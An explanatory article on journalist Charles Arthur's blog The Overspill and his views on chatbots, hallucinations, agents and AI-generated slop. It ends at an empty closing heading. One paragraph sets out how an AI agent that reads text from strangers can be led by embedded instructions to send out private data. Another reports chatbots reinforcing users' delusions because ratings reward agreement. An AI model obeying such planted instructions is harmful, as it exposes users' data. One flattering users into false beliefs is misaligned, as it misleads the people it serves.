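# Charles Arthur on generative AI and large language models in The Overspill

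## What is The Overspill, and how does Charles Arthur comment in it?

Charles Arthur is a British journalist who has written about science and technology for more than thirty years. He was technology editor of The Guardian from 2005 to 2014. He now runs The Overspill, a blog of links to other people's articles, and usually quotes a passage from each article and adds a comment. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the links have been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from existing examples. In one post of November 2026, seven of the ten links concerned generative AI wholly or in part.

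Arthur therefore gives most of his views on the subject in scattered remarks of one to five sentences, each placed under someone else's words. To learn his opinion, a reader has to separate his words from the other writer's and then decide how seriously to take a one-line joke.

### Arthur's career

*Charles Arthur*, a biography by the publisher Kogan Page, lists Computer Weekly, Business Magazine and New Scientist among his early employers. From 1995 to the end of 2004, a period that included the dot-com boom, he covered technology, science and the environment for The Independent. In *you are here*, a page of his personal site from about 2011, Arthur recalls that a study, which he doesn't name, found him the most sceptical journalist in Fleet Street about the dot-coms' prospects. On the same page, he points to technology predictions he published in The Independent at the start of 2003, 2004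 and 2005, and invites readers to judge their accuracy. He has continued to make predictions, including one about AI-generated content in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared.

Arthur singled out one achievement from his Guardian years, the Free Our Data campaign, which he started with Mike Cross in March 2006. The campaign pressed the British government to let anyone reuse its non-personal data for free, including the maps that the Ordnance Survey then had to sell.

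His literary agency, Pew Literary, credits him in *Charles Arthur* with two scoops, on the failure of Amazon's Fire Phone and on BlackBerry's huge stock of unsold PlayBook tablets. He found both by connecting separate pieces of public data. He likes doing simple calculations on the blog too. In *Start Up No.2688*, in June 2026, he linked to a report that Apple would raise prices, compared an estimated $1,299 for the next iPhone Pro with the previous $1,099, and calculated an 18% increase.

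Simon & Schuster lists two specialist books by Arthur: *Digital Wars*, on the competition between Apple, Google and Microsoft, and *Cyber Wars*. In 2018 he was a visiting fellow at Cambridge University, where he studied how time spent online affected people and polarised their opinions. That research led to *Social Warming* (2021), the book most relevant to his views on AI.

### The format of a Start Up post

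Each numbered edition of the blog is a "Start Up" post, a format that predates the numbering. In April, the Guardian's *Boot up* (2014) offered "a burst of 11 links for you to chew over", picked by the paper's technology team. By December, Arthur's *Start up* (2014) was offering "a selection of 10 links for you" on his own site. He probably took the format with him when he left the paper, though neither post confirms it.

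The layout has changed little since. Arthur's *Start Up No.2782*, from November 2026, is typical. The headline lists four of the day's stories and ends "and more". Below it is a photograph from Flickr, with a caption about one of the links, in this case one about a privacy setting in Apple's Safari browser. Next are an invitation to sign up by email, the number of links with a tiny joke ("Chewing it over"), and the links themselves.

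Every link has the article's headline, the outlet and usually the writer's name. The extract follows, between the marks » and «. An ellipsis at the start of a paragraph shows where Arthur has cut something. Anything after the closing « is his own comment, unless he opens a second pair of marks to quote more. He sometimes writes a line of introduction before the extract. At the foot of the post he advertises *Social Warming* and includes a regular line for corrections, "Errata, corrigenda and ai no corrida".

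*Colours, names and numbers* (2016), a longer piece on the blog about Apple's product names, promised readers a Start Up post "each day", but the post numbers show a rate of a little over four a week. Arthur (2025) wrote *Start Up No.2569* at the end of November 2025, and No. 2782 followed about 50 weeks later, in November 2026, a difference of 213 posts. That rate fits a weekday schedule with holidays, such as the break in Arthur (2015), *Start up*, where he signed off for the year and promised to return on 11 January. At nine or ten links a post, he gets through about 2,000 links a year.

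### One item, taken apart

No. 2782 links to "Agnotological AI", an essay by the critic Rob Horning about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Agnotology is the study of how ignorance comes about.

The words between the marks are all Horning's. He grants that LLMs produce inaccurate information, but thinks people focus on this too easily. He worries more that the models may "undermine our interest in learning anything", accurate or not. He argues that because a model immediately answers any question, however obscure or open-ended, people come to value convenience for its own sake, even in learning. Knowledge that took no effort to discover then starts to seem trivial, and people want to know things less.

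Arthur begins his reply with "Then again" and writes that an LLM was very useful when he had long since lost his oven's instruction book and could not work out which model it was or how to change its clock. He says this "sure feels like knowledge."

Arthur disagrees with the extract here, so a reader who took it for his opinion would misunderstand him. His comment is a fair counterexample to the broad claim that instant answers make knowledge less valuable, since nobody's curiosity suffers from being spared a search for an oven manual. It is less effective against Horning's main point, which concerns what happens to the desire to learn once people expect equally fast answers to harder questions. Arthur doesn't address that. The remark is good evidence that he finds chatbots useful for small practical problems, but weak evidence of any settled view about AI and learning.

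### Comments, wording and bare links

Three kinds of evidence bear on what Arthur thinks, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. his own comment on an extract;
2. his wording of a post's headline, or a note he adds in brackets;
3. the mere choice of a link, with no comment.

Arthur's comments are the strongest evidence of his views. He commented on 53 of the 57 links in six posts between August 2024 and November 2026 (Nos. 2279, 2355, 2637, 2688, 2781 and 2782). The comments need careful reading because many are ironic, such as his question in *Start Up No.2637* about why Google would ever give up its "delicious, tasty AI". Others are first guesses. In No. 2781, he wrote that France's attribution of a cyberattack on supermarket fridges to Iran "torpedoes my thinking that this was script kiddies", meaning amateur hackers.

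Arthur's headlines are weaker evidence of his views than they look, because he often borrows their wording. No. 2636 opens with "the hypocrisy at the heart of AI tech", which closely follows the headline of the Atlantic article he was linking to, "The hypocrisy at the heart of the AI industry". About the most a headline can show is a small change of his own, as in *Start Up No.2627*, which refers to "the phantoms of British AI 'investment'". The Guardian's headline had already put "phantom investments" in quotation marks. Arthur moved the marks to enclose only "investment", which makes the doubt about the money slightly stronger.

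Arthur also sometimes uses a headline to summarise a view he goes on to question. "The wrong talk about AI", in No. 2782, summarises the argument of Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer, that Silicon Valley's leaders are turning Americans against a useful technology by talking about doom. Arthur agrees that the forecasts are discouraging. But he says Lanier has turned up at each innovation to tell people they are doing it wrong, and wonders whether Lanier is Cassandra or "just a big moany guy".

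Most of the bracketed notes inside extracts only add a date or convert units. But in one from December 2024, in *Start Up No.2355*, Arthur told readers that he had "slightly tweaked" a passage about a 3D-printed gun to avoid assuming a killer's identity. He had a good legal reason for the change, but it means that extracts are not always word-for-word copies.

Arthur posts some links without comment, including the one that opens the same post, a Gizmodo report on a study of nearly 68 million research papers. Scientists who used AI tools published 67% more papers a year than those who did not, and their papers were cited more than three times as often, but their work covered a narrower set of topics. The link alone doesn't show that Arthur thinks AI is bad for science. He also left items on a crashed Mars helicopter and on doomscrolling without comment that day.

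A link in The Overspill shows that Arthur found an article interesting enough to pass on, and a run of links on one subject shows that the subject holds his attention, but only his own words show whether he agrees. In two consecutive posts from June 2026, for example, he linked to opposing views of Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s. In No. 2687 he linked to a defence of the ban and sided with it ("Doing is better than not doing"), and in the next post he linked to the journalist Lewis Goodall, who was sceptical of it.

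### Social Warming and the newsletter

*Social Warming* argues that social networks divide people as a side effect. The networks make their money from attention, so they tune their algorithms, the rules that decide what each user sees, to increase engagement (clicks, replies, shares and time spent). Angry and divisive posts get a lot of engagement, so the algorithms show them to more people. Users notice what gets a response and post more of it, and groups become more hostile to one another. Like global warming, the division builds up from things people do for other reasons. Dorian Lynskey's endorsement of the book, which the bookseller Abbey's quotes, blames "arrogance and greed", but the process would work without much of either.

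Arthur applies the same reasoning to AI. When Google began replacing news headlines in its search results with AI-written ones, it called the change a small experiment. Arthur expected "plenty of A/B testing", in which a company shows different versions to different users and compares the results. He thought the outcome would decide whether the practice spread to all news. His prediction did not depend on whether anyone at Google wished to mislead readers.

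Arthur also writes a Substack newsletter named after the book, where he argues at more length than the blog allows. Its later issues turned towards AI. Reletter's *Social Warming by Charles Arthur*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists the five latest, three of which are about chatbots or machine-made content. The most recent is "Oh no: chatbots suffer from social warming too".

That issue was by then seven months old. The directory still described the newsletter as active and weekly, with 124 issues, but it had published nothing in those seven months and so had effectively paused. It is unclear whether Arthur resumed it later in 2026. In 2024 he told readers in *Start Up No.2279* that a new issue was due that Friday, while Nos. 2780 to 2782, from November 2026, carry no such notice. This is only weak evidence that the newsletter was still paused, because those three posts came out early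 in the week, and No. 2355, also published early in the week, had no notice when the newsletter was certainly running.

### What an LLM is, and why it can be fluently wrong

A large language model is a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

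In training, the model predicts the next token of a real text and compares its prediction with the token that came next. It then adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. After a great many corrections, the model has learned grammar, tone and many facts. It learns the capital of France, for example, because "Paris" nearly always follows "The capital of France is". Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds helpfully to requests.

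The basic procedure does not distinguish a true continuation from a plausible one. For well-known facts, the plausible continuation is also the true one. But if someone asks for the birthday of an obscure local councillor, the training text may have contained that date once or never, even though it contained thousands of other birthdays. A made-up date such as "14 March 1961" fits the sentence as well as the correct one, and the model can produce it in the same assured tone. If the developers' tests give credit for correct answers and none for "I don't know", training also rewards guessing.

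A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Invented quotations are a common form, as the senior journalist Peter Vandermeersch learned after publishing dozens of them. Many chatbots can now search the web or run a calculation before replying, which helps, but the model still generates its answer token by token and can misreport what it found.

A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so it helps to see how it reached them. In March 2026 Arthur wrote that 92 antiprotons would release only 3×10^-8 joules if they touched ordinary matter, enough to lift a speck of dust about three metres. He credited the comparison to "ChatGPT, showing its working". The energy figure is easy to check, since the antiprotons and the matter they destroy have a combined mass of about 3×10^-25 kilograms, and multiplying that by the square of the speed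 of light gives roughly 3×10^-8 joules. That would lift a speck three metres if the speck weighed about a millionth of a gram.

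## How far does he trust what chatbots say and do?

In 2024 Arthur asked readers not to consult ChatGPT for answers to questions, but by 2026 he was using it himself, for an antimatter calculation and for his oven clock. He had not become a convert, though. He has never set out a rule for when to trust a chatbot, but most of his comments are consistent with using one where mistakes would soon show and being wary elsewhere.

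### First reactions

About two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in the last post of 2022, Arthur (2022) linked to a Reuters report on how OpenAI planned to make money. An investor told Reuters that marketing was one of the clearest businesses for chatbots. The firm Jasper said it had attracted 80,000 marketers, who used its OpenAI-based software to draft adverts, emails and blogs. Arthur's only comment was "As expected: churning out market splodge is going to be big business." He was sure the product would sell, but he evidently thought little of the writing it produced.

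He was kinder the same day about Riffusion, a program that makes music with an image generator. Its two developers trained the generator further on pictures of sound, called spectrograms, and converted the pictures it then produced into audio. Arthur called it clever and thought artists would want to use its transitions, such as one from a typewriter to a sort of West African jazz.

In January, Arthur (2023) called ChatGPT a "great advance" in *Start Up No.1931*, adding that this was how it looked at present. He was commenting on an article about Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor who had become suspicious of the best essay in his class because it was so good. The student admitted that ChatGPT had written it. Aumann decided to make students write first drafts in the classroom and explain every later revision. Arthur enjoyed the irony that a new technology might return universities to methods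 the ancient Greeks would have recognised, and asked whether the AI or the teaching was the problem.

One post earlier he had called a set of AI-made stills "remarkable, evocative pictures". They showed a film that never existed, a 1976 version of "Tron" by the Chilean director Alejandro Jodorowsky.

Later that month, Arthur (2023), in *Start Up No.1941*, linked to a Vanity Fair round-up of journalists' opinions of ChatGPT. The veteran journalist Steve Brill thought skilled reporters were safe, because a chatbot could not do the 15 interviews he required of his students. Arthur noticed how many commentators had concluded their own jobs would be fine. He then relayed a podcaster's worry that ChatGPT could eliminate many jobs in tech support.

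The same post includes a story about a different kind of AI, a military camera system trained on Marines walking about. Eight Marines then got past it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a cardboard box and another dressed as a fir tree. Arthur joked that there would still be jobs for night guards. In these early posts he was mostly interested in what the systems could do, and wrote little about whether chatbots' answers were true.

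### Copilot, Coca-Cola and the MAHA report

By August 2024 he was paying more attention to errors. Arthur's *Start Up No.2274* opens with a report by Matthias Bastian of The Decoder about Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. A veteran German court reporter had typed in his own name and location to see how Copilot would handle articles from his culture blog. The answers described him as a man convicted of child abuse and exploiting dependents, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital, and an undertaker who preyed on grieving women. They called it unfortunate that such a man had a family, and gave his full address, his phone number and a route planner.

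The likely cause is that the reporter's name appeared on many articles about crimes like these. A system that continues text by probability keeps no separate record of who wrote a story and who was on trial in it.

The extract has "[name omitted because why feed the mistake?]" in place of the man's name. Arthur almost certainly wrote the note, since he puts similar asides into other people's text, such as an explanation of graham crackers for English readers in *Start Up No.2449*. His comment on Copilot also refers to the story "in its original form", which implies that he had changed it.

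In that comment, Arthur feared that news coverage would make matters worse by giving chatbots more text that linked the reporter to the crimes. He also thought the case showed why the Right To Be Forgotten matters, "to get this junk out of the system". That right lets people in the European Union ask search engines to remove certain results about them and ask organisations to erase their personal data.

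The extract contains some evidence against his fear. When Bastian asked Copilot about the reporter again, the answer drew on a German broadcaster's account of the affair and correctly described the accusations as false. Erasure would also be harder than Arthur suggests. A search engine can drop a link to a false article, but there was apparently no such article in this case. Copilot had produced the accusations itself, probably from accurate court reports. Microsoft could block answers about the reporter, but that is a cruder remedy.

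A less harmful case appears in Arthur's *Start Up No.2436* from May 2025. Coca-Cola had launched an advertising campaign about famous authors who mentioned the drink, and the firm behind the campaign said it had used AI to scan books for them. One advert shows someone typing a sentence from "Extreme Metaphors by J.G Ballard", with the date 1967.

*Extreme Metaphors* is a collection of interviews with Ballard, not a book he wrote. Dan O'Hara and Simon Sellars edited and published it in 2012, three years after his death. Ballard spoke the quoted words in English to a French magazine in 1985. The magazine printed them in French, and O'Hara translated them back into English for the book. O'Hara told Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, whose article exposed the mistakes, that he was the only person who had ever typed that exact sentence in English.

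Arthur added that the advert misspells "Shanghai", which infuriated O'Hara, and that the AI would "have to answer to the Coca-Cola Corporation", a joke adapted from the film *Dr Strangelove*. His headline, "Coca-Cola chatbot hallucinates Ballard", is a little inaccurate, because the extract doesn't mention a chatbot and the quotation had a real source. The errors were in the authorship and the date, and 1967 probably came from the book's subtitle, which dates the interviews to 1967-2008.

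Later in May 2025, Arthur covered a report on children's health from the Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission. The report ran to 78 pages with 522 references and was produced in a little over three months. The news site NOTUS checked the references and found seven studies that did not appear to exist. One had a plausible title about teenagers' mental health during the pandemic and listed Katherine Keyes, a Columbia University epidemiologist, as an author. Keyes studies anxiety in teenagers, but she had not written it. Other researchers complained that the report misrepresented their real work. The government then posted a corrected version.

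Arthur wrote, "Of course they used a chatbot to compile it". The CNN extract he was quoting does not mention a chatbot, so this is his inference. It is a reasonable one, because inventing a paper and attributing it to a real specialist in the right field is a typical LLM error. He was mainly angry at the people involved. He asked how anyone could fail to check such a thing, and called the work "slovenly and stupid".

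A quick check might not have caught the seven invented studies, because a random sample of ten of the 522 references would have included none of them about 87% of the time. But a government that publishes a health policy can be expected to check every reference, so Arthur's verdict seems fair.

### Google's summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, reach people who only meant to search and who, unlike chatbot users, may not know where the answer came from. Arthur discussed them in "Slopping over the edge", a 2024 essay for his newsletter Social Warming. Early versions had recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. He argued that the flaw remained, and that unless Google was extremely confident that the links behind a summary were accurate, it would misinform people and might put their lives at risk.

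In January, Arthur (2026) returned to the subject in *Start Up No.2595* with a Guardian investigation that had found false medical advice in Google's summaries. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the exact opposite of the right advice and might increase patients' risk of dying. Others gave wrong normal ranges for liver tests, so someone with serious liver disease could mistake a bad result for a good one and skip a follow-up appointment. Google replied that the vast majority of its summaries were accurate and that the ones in question linked to reputable sources. It removed some of these summaries within days.

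Arthur wrote that it is "always the same pattern", in which a company releases an incomplete tool without explaining the risks. He had seen it with the first search sites, then with Google's search engine and now with the summaries. He added that Google apologises each time and carries on.

If Google was right about the reputable links, the model can distort even accurate sources. Arthur had come across the problem in December 2024, when Apple's new software for summarising iPhone notifications produced a false headline, wrongly attributed to the BBC, saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Earlier, the software had shortened a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". Arthur wrote that Apple must have expected some mistakes, but that it was hard to see how the company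 could prevent "this sort of mangling".

This is a better diagnosis than the one in his newsletter essay, and it covers more of his cases. The invented quotations that Peter Vandermeersch published arose in the same way. He had asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM to summarise reports, and published quotations from the summaries without checking them. Seven people told NRC, a newspaper he used to edit, that they never said what he attributed to them. Arthur responded by describing an emoji with its head in its hands.

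Arthur was much more hopeful about AI video than about Apple's summaries, for which he offered no forecast of improvement. In the post before the Apple item, a reviewer complained that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had given a cat a second tail. Arthur answered that "this is the worst that Sora is going to be", and that each version would improve until even the worst was good enough.

### Code, spreadsheets and "alien minds"

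The 2024 essay also contains the closest thing he has written to a ranking of chatbot uses. He wrote in Social Warming that people were using ChatGPT to answer questions "(please don't do this)" and to help with programming "(more tolerable)". He also mentioned emails and marketing copy, but didn't judge those uses. He didn't explain why programming was more tolerable, but an obvious reason is that a program with an error will often fail when someone runs it, whereas a false answer about a stranger's criminal record looks like a true one.

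Arthur linked to a study in which Giskard, a French AI testing company, found that models made more factual errors when users or developers asked for short replies, especially to questions with a false premise such as "Briefly tell me why Japan won WWII". Giskard suggested that a short reply leaves no space to correct the premise. "So we're stuck with prolix machines?" Arthur asked. Perhaps not, since a reply as short as "Japan lost" would correct the premise.

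In the same post he considered an estimate by an executive at Databricks, a data company, that coding accounted for half of all LLM use. Arthur thought this showed how something could be huge in one field while "probably" having little impact more widely. He ended with "But that impact…" and followed this with a link to an essay by a software engineer who had lost his job, applied for almost 800 others and was now delivering food from a trailer in rural New York.

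Tiernan Ray, a writer for ZDNET, spent weeks making business plans with ChatGPT and found that errors accumulated as the sessions grew longer. At one point it gave the number of subscribers in month 60 as 9,200, though a table it had produced moments earlier showed 10,228. This 10% error was in a figure that determined the value of the whole business. Arthur's practical advice, in *Start Up No.2517* in September 2025, assumed that people would go on using chatbots: "You have to ride these things hard".

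Arthur's praise became warmer in January 2026, when he linked to an article by two Wall Street Journal columnists with no programming skills. They had built the article's interactive page with Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that turns written requests into working software. He was pleased that people could use it through a desktop app, without "futzing around with the Terminal", the text window in which programmers type commands. The article describes coding tools spreading to people who had never written a program, which weakens his guess eight months earlier that such tools mattered little outside programming.

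In the same post he called isometric.nyc "indeed remarkable". Andy Coenen used image generators and coding agents to make this giant map of New York in the style of a 1990s computer game, and Arthur recommended Coenen's notes on the process to anyone building things with LLMs. Arthur had already been just as enthusiastic about the imaginary film stills three years before, but his opinion of coding with LLMs did improve. He had earlier called it "more tolerable", and now he urged readers to learn about it.

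He still did not think that the models reasoned like people. The same post has an essay by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein on the document setting out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Arthur picked up on the phrase "alien minds" in the essay's title, writing that LLMs "seem to think like we do – but they don't." That would explain why he could admire the software and distrust the medical summaries in the same post. A person who could build a map of New York would probably not give two different totals for the same column, but an LLM's skill at one task is a poor guide to its reliability at another.

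### Agents, toys and delusions

Arthur is warier of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer instead of only answering questions. In September 2025 he linked to an essay by the programmer Sophie Alpert, who explained that desktop operating systems have no good way to let a program use everything except, say, the password manager and the bank. Alpert also cited the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent being able to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can easily steal data from such an agent by writing text that includes instructions to send it. Arthur agreed that the "headlong rush" to give untested programs full control of a computer made little sense.

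Arthur was relaxed about AI toys. Arwa Mahdawi of the Guardian had let her four-year-old daughter play with Grem, a $99 stuffed alien that used OpenAI's technology to hold conversations. The girl told Grem she loved it, as she told all her toys, but Grem replied "I love you too!" By the third day she was bored. Grem misheard her, repeated the same riddle about an elephant and sometimes lost its internet connection. "Maybe we're safe, for a bit", Arthur wrote. The toy's faults had kept the child safe, and he plainly did not expect them to last.

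A 2025 essay for his newsletter, "Retraining Pandora's Chinese Box", addressed a more serious problem, chatbots that feed their users' delusions. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. A user with a false belief can then receive fluent support for it for hours. *Social Warming* describes a similar process, in which social networks promote whatever gets a response, and the title of a later issue, "Oh no: chatbots suffer from social warming too", suggests that Arthur saw the similarity. Advice to check the answers doesn't help much here, because a deluded person has no reason to doubt an answer that agrees with them.

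### His doubts and the models of late 2026

Arthur has asked people not to put factual questions to ChatGPT. That advice still looks right for some leading models but too sweeping for others, because they differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

A model that rarely guessed would still not settle the argument about Google's summaries, because software can also make mistakes when the facts are in the text it is summarising. This happened with the iPhone headline and Vandermeersch's quotations.

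The case for doubting what the models can do is much weaker. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved open mathematical problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, used a ChatGPT subscription to resolve a conjecture by a method no human had thought of. In May 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and believed the number could grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than that.

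The Mathematical Association of America was less impressed by the method. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* says the model used strategies that mathematicians had already explored. The model assumed that Erdős was wrong and applied known approaches until one produced a counterexample. But the same article says that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity, and bigger results have followed. So when Arthur says that LLMs don't think as we do, he can't mean that they are unable to find anything new.

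Mathematics suits his approach to trust because other people can check a proof line by line. Within weeks, human mathematicians had checked this proof and improved on it. His advice to push the models hard has also held up. Willison (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, who fixed a graphics driver fault with an AI that "was ready to give up several times" but kept analysing the problem when he pushed it. Torvalds let it write the note accompanying the fix.

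Torvalds could judge the result because he understood the code. Willison also quotes a bleaker account of a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug that even Anthropic's Fable model cannot trace. When one developer asks the colleague who built the feature where its data comes from, the colleague doesn't know and asks Claude. That team can check its code no more easily than a patient can check a medical summary, so Arthur's reason for finding code "more tolerable" doesn't apply.

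## What does he think AI-generated content is doing to the web?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Arthur predicted that machine-made content would flood the internet and that people would enjoy it. The prediction, made in his newsletter essay *The approaching tsunami of addictive AI-created content will overwhelm us*, is specific enough to test. He has returned to the subject many times since, usually with some irritation at the companies that profit from such content.

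### The forecast

Arthur began with the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go. (Arthur says they played seven games, but they played five, of which Lee won one.) AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished experts because no human at that level would have considered it. Arthur suspected that machines tuned to hold people's attention might similarly discover what people find irresistible.

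His argument has four premises:

1. Companies such as TikTok have built their whole business on capturing attention.
2. AI systems can produce limitless amounts of content.
3. The companies' algorithms already select whatever each person finds compelling.
4. People like spending time on things they find compelling.

He concluded that software would generate huge and growing amounts of what people watch, look at and read, and that "the humans will be more and more happy about it."

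Most of this was already true in 2022. The average TikTok user, he wrote, spent 52 minutes a day on the app, and the image generator Midjourney could turn a line of text into a picture fit for the cover of a science fiction novel. Software that made video from text was at an early stage, but he thought it might catch up within a few years. (One of his TikTok figures looks wrong. He also has 60% of users spending more than ten hours a week there, which would account for the entire average and leave almost nothing for everyone else.)

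He even sketched a production line in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, would write requests for Midjourney, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) would pick out the pictures people were likely to enjoy. A GAN consists of two programs, one that makes images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A GAN is an odd choice for picking enjoyable pictures, because the judging program learns what looks real, not what people like. TikTok's algorithm, which was also on Arthur's list, would do this better.

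Arthur also expected "a premium on good, human-generated content". But he compared the future to *Fahrenheit 451* without the book burning, because nobody would bother with a book when there was something fascinating to watch.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that compelling content makes people happy. Arthur, who wrote *Social Warming*, had good reason to know that time spent is a poor measure of happiness, since anger also holds people's attention.

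Doug Belshaw, an early reader, wrote in *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse* that Arthur "scaremongers", but agreed with him that nobody was ready. Belshaw discussed Arthur's essay alongside a similar forecast by Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive. In Lessin's five-step history of media, celebrity magazines lose to posts from friends, friends lose to professional celebrities, celebrities lose to videos by anyone at all that an algorithm picks, and those videos lose to pure AI content.

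### Slop arrives

"Slopping over the edge" came out at the end of September 2024, the week Mark Zuckerberg announced AI-made images for Instagram feeds. By then people were calling such content "slop", which Arthur defined in Social Warming as the AI equivalent of spam, produced in overwhelming volumes to attract attention and, if possible, money.

He started from the closure of iMore, a 16-year-old Apple news site. Its editor, Gerald Lynch, gave little explanation, but mentioned "AI advances" among the things making publishing harder. Arthur read this as a hint that small sites can't compete with the slop that fills search results. He explained that news sites get a surprising share of their readers from search and have few exclusives that a machine can't copy or summarise. The reasoning is sound enough, but iMore is weak evidence for it, since Lynch also blamed the general competition for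 readers' time and gave no figures.

Arthur had better evidence for his explanation of why slop spreads. An article in The Conversation drew on interviews with people who make it for TikTok. TikTok rewards them for following trends, prefers new material and encourages them not to polish it, which suits anyone with a program that makes crude videos quickly. Arthur added that the platforms were content with this because people stayed engaged, and that they would otherwise have changed the incentives.

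Yet Arthur himself enjoyed clips of a fake Gordon Ramsay, the celebrity chef, apparently made with the video generator Hailuo AI. Each moment follows sensibly from the last but the whole is nonsense, as in a dream. In AI videos of this kind, a person's feet may turn into rocket engines. Arthur called it "insanity, but also absolutely enthralling", and thought a film director might use such a program to make a dream sequence. It was honest of him to admit this in an essay against slop, and his reaction is a good example of what he forecast. But he enjoyed not knowing what would come next, and that pleasure tends to fade.

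He ended by complaining that "we're being flooded, and we're really not caring." One reader replied that people don't have the time or money to care. Their workloads had grown since the pandemic, and their bosses wanted customised graphics for social media without paying anyone to make them, so they used whatever got the job done. Another reader welcomed the flood, because people would go back to trusted sources as the rest became useless.

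Arthur explains AI content by the competition for attention, but the overworked reader had noticed that a good deal of it isn't meant to attract attention and is there because somebody had a space to fill and no budget.

### Fake bands

A month before that essay, in No. 2279, Arthur had linked to a Slate article about mysterious bands on Spotify. The Highway Outlaws, the Waterfront Wranglers and the Saltwater Saddles had hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners, no social media presence and biographies that read as if ChatGPT had written them. They performed only covers, which someone had slipped into popular playlists among versions by real artists. A lawyer for the label said it had documents showing that human musicians were involved, but would not answer further questions.

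"Does Spotify care? Does it hell", Arthur wrote. He said human artists would lose money to fake bands, because Spotify pools what it pays out and divides it by hours played. (It actually counts plays, but the argument is the same.) If the pool is £1 million a month and human musicians get all 100 million plays, each play earns 1p. If fake bands then add 10 million plays, each play earns about 0.91p, and the human musicians lose about £91,000 in total, even though people listen to them as much as before.

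People could always record anonymous covers, and the Reddit user who exposed the country bands said something similar had gone on for years in ambient music and jazz. AI made it possible for anyone to do it with vocals. In the same post, Arthur accepted the same point about pictures, which The Verge's Jess Weatherbed made in reply to people who say Photoshop could already fake anything. Faking a photograph by hand takes software, suitable source images and an eye for light and shadow. Arthur agreed that AI was "way more easy", and said he had never got the hang of Photoshop.

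The fakes have since become bolder. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Luke Temple woke up to messages about a new song by his band, Here We Go Magic, which had released nothing since 2015. Somebody had put an AI-made track called "Water Spring Mountain" on Spotify, Tidal and YouTube under the band's name. Spotify said in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks. It now also has an "AI Persona" badge. As Stock and Tupot explain in *Spotify Made a Rule About Faces*, the badge classifies the performer's identity, not the music. It may help listeners, but it doesn't address Arthur's objection, which was about the money.

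### The end of Sora

OpenAI came close to building what Arthur had forecast. Its video generator, Sora, had an app like TikTok, and Disney had agreed to license its characters for use in it. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026.

Arthur thought people had enjoyed making AI videos of themselves "for about five minutes", until the novelty wore off and they began to wonder what it was for, while the copyright problems remained. This is a guess, since OpenAI gave no reason, and The Verge's article pointed to another possible reason, Sam Altman's alarm that ChatGPT might be falling behind Google's Gemini. Arthur was also amazed that OpenAI would turn away a billion dollars of "income – not investment" from Disney, but he was mistaken, as the extract directly above his comment says that Disney was going to invest the money.

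If his guess is right, it counts against his own forecast. In 2022 he assumed content only had to be compelling, and in December 2024 he was confident that Sora's pictures would keep improving. By 2026 he was asking "what is the utility of this?", a question he hadn't raised in the original essay.

### King Canute and YouTube

In the summer of 2025 Arthur wrote a newsletter essay called "King Canute announces fabulous new policies to stop tide of AI slop". In the popular version of the legend, Canute orders the tide to turn, but it keeps coming in. In the opening, which Reletter reproduces, Arthur recalls Elon Musk's promise to clean up Twitter, and a caption describes Google's video generator Veo 3 as "already inspiring people on YouTube". Google also owns YouTube, so it was selling a video generator while having to manage the generated videos on its own platform.

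Macao News reported that YouTube had just updated a rule against sharing advertising revenue with makers of "repetitious" or "inauthentic" content. YouTube had an obvious reason to enforce the rule leniently. AI videos were raising its views and advertising income, according to Olson in *AI slop goes mainstream as YouTube cashes in*.

In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority for the year and promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). YouTube then deleted 16 large slop channels. OutlierKit's *YouTube's AI Slop Crackdown* (2026), a page by a company that sells tools to YouTubers, says they had a total of 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and about $9.8m a year in revenue, or some $600,000 per channel.

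Those sums are large for the owners but very small for YouTube. The company said in 2025 that its short videos alone were getting about 200 billion views a day, which is 4.7 billion every 34 minutes.

In May 2026 YouTube began to label AI-made videos automatically. Its systems have also wrongly banned creators, including a stop-motion cookery channel and a 3D animator, according to Summify, which publishes machine-written summaries of videos. These creators make their videos slowly and by hand, but the results resemble slop.

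Arthur's joke about Canute is a little unfair, because YouTube never ordered AI content as a whole to stop. He was also too cynical in 2024 when he implied that platforms would leave the incentives alone as long as people kept watching, since YouTube removed those 16 channels while enormous numbers of people were watching them. Platformer's *Notes on the third era of slop*, from the summer of 2026, describes some platforms turning against AI content while others embrace it.

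### Was he right?

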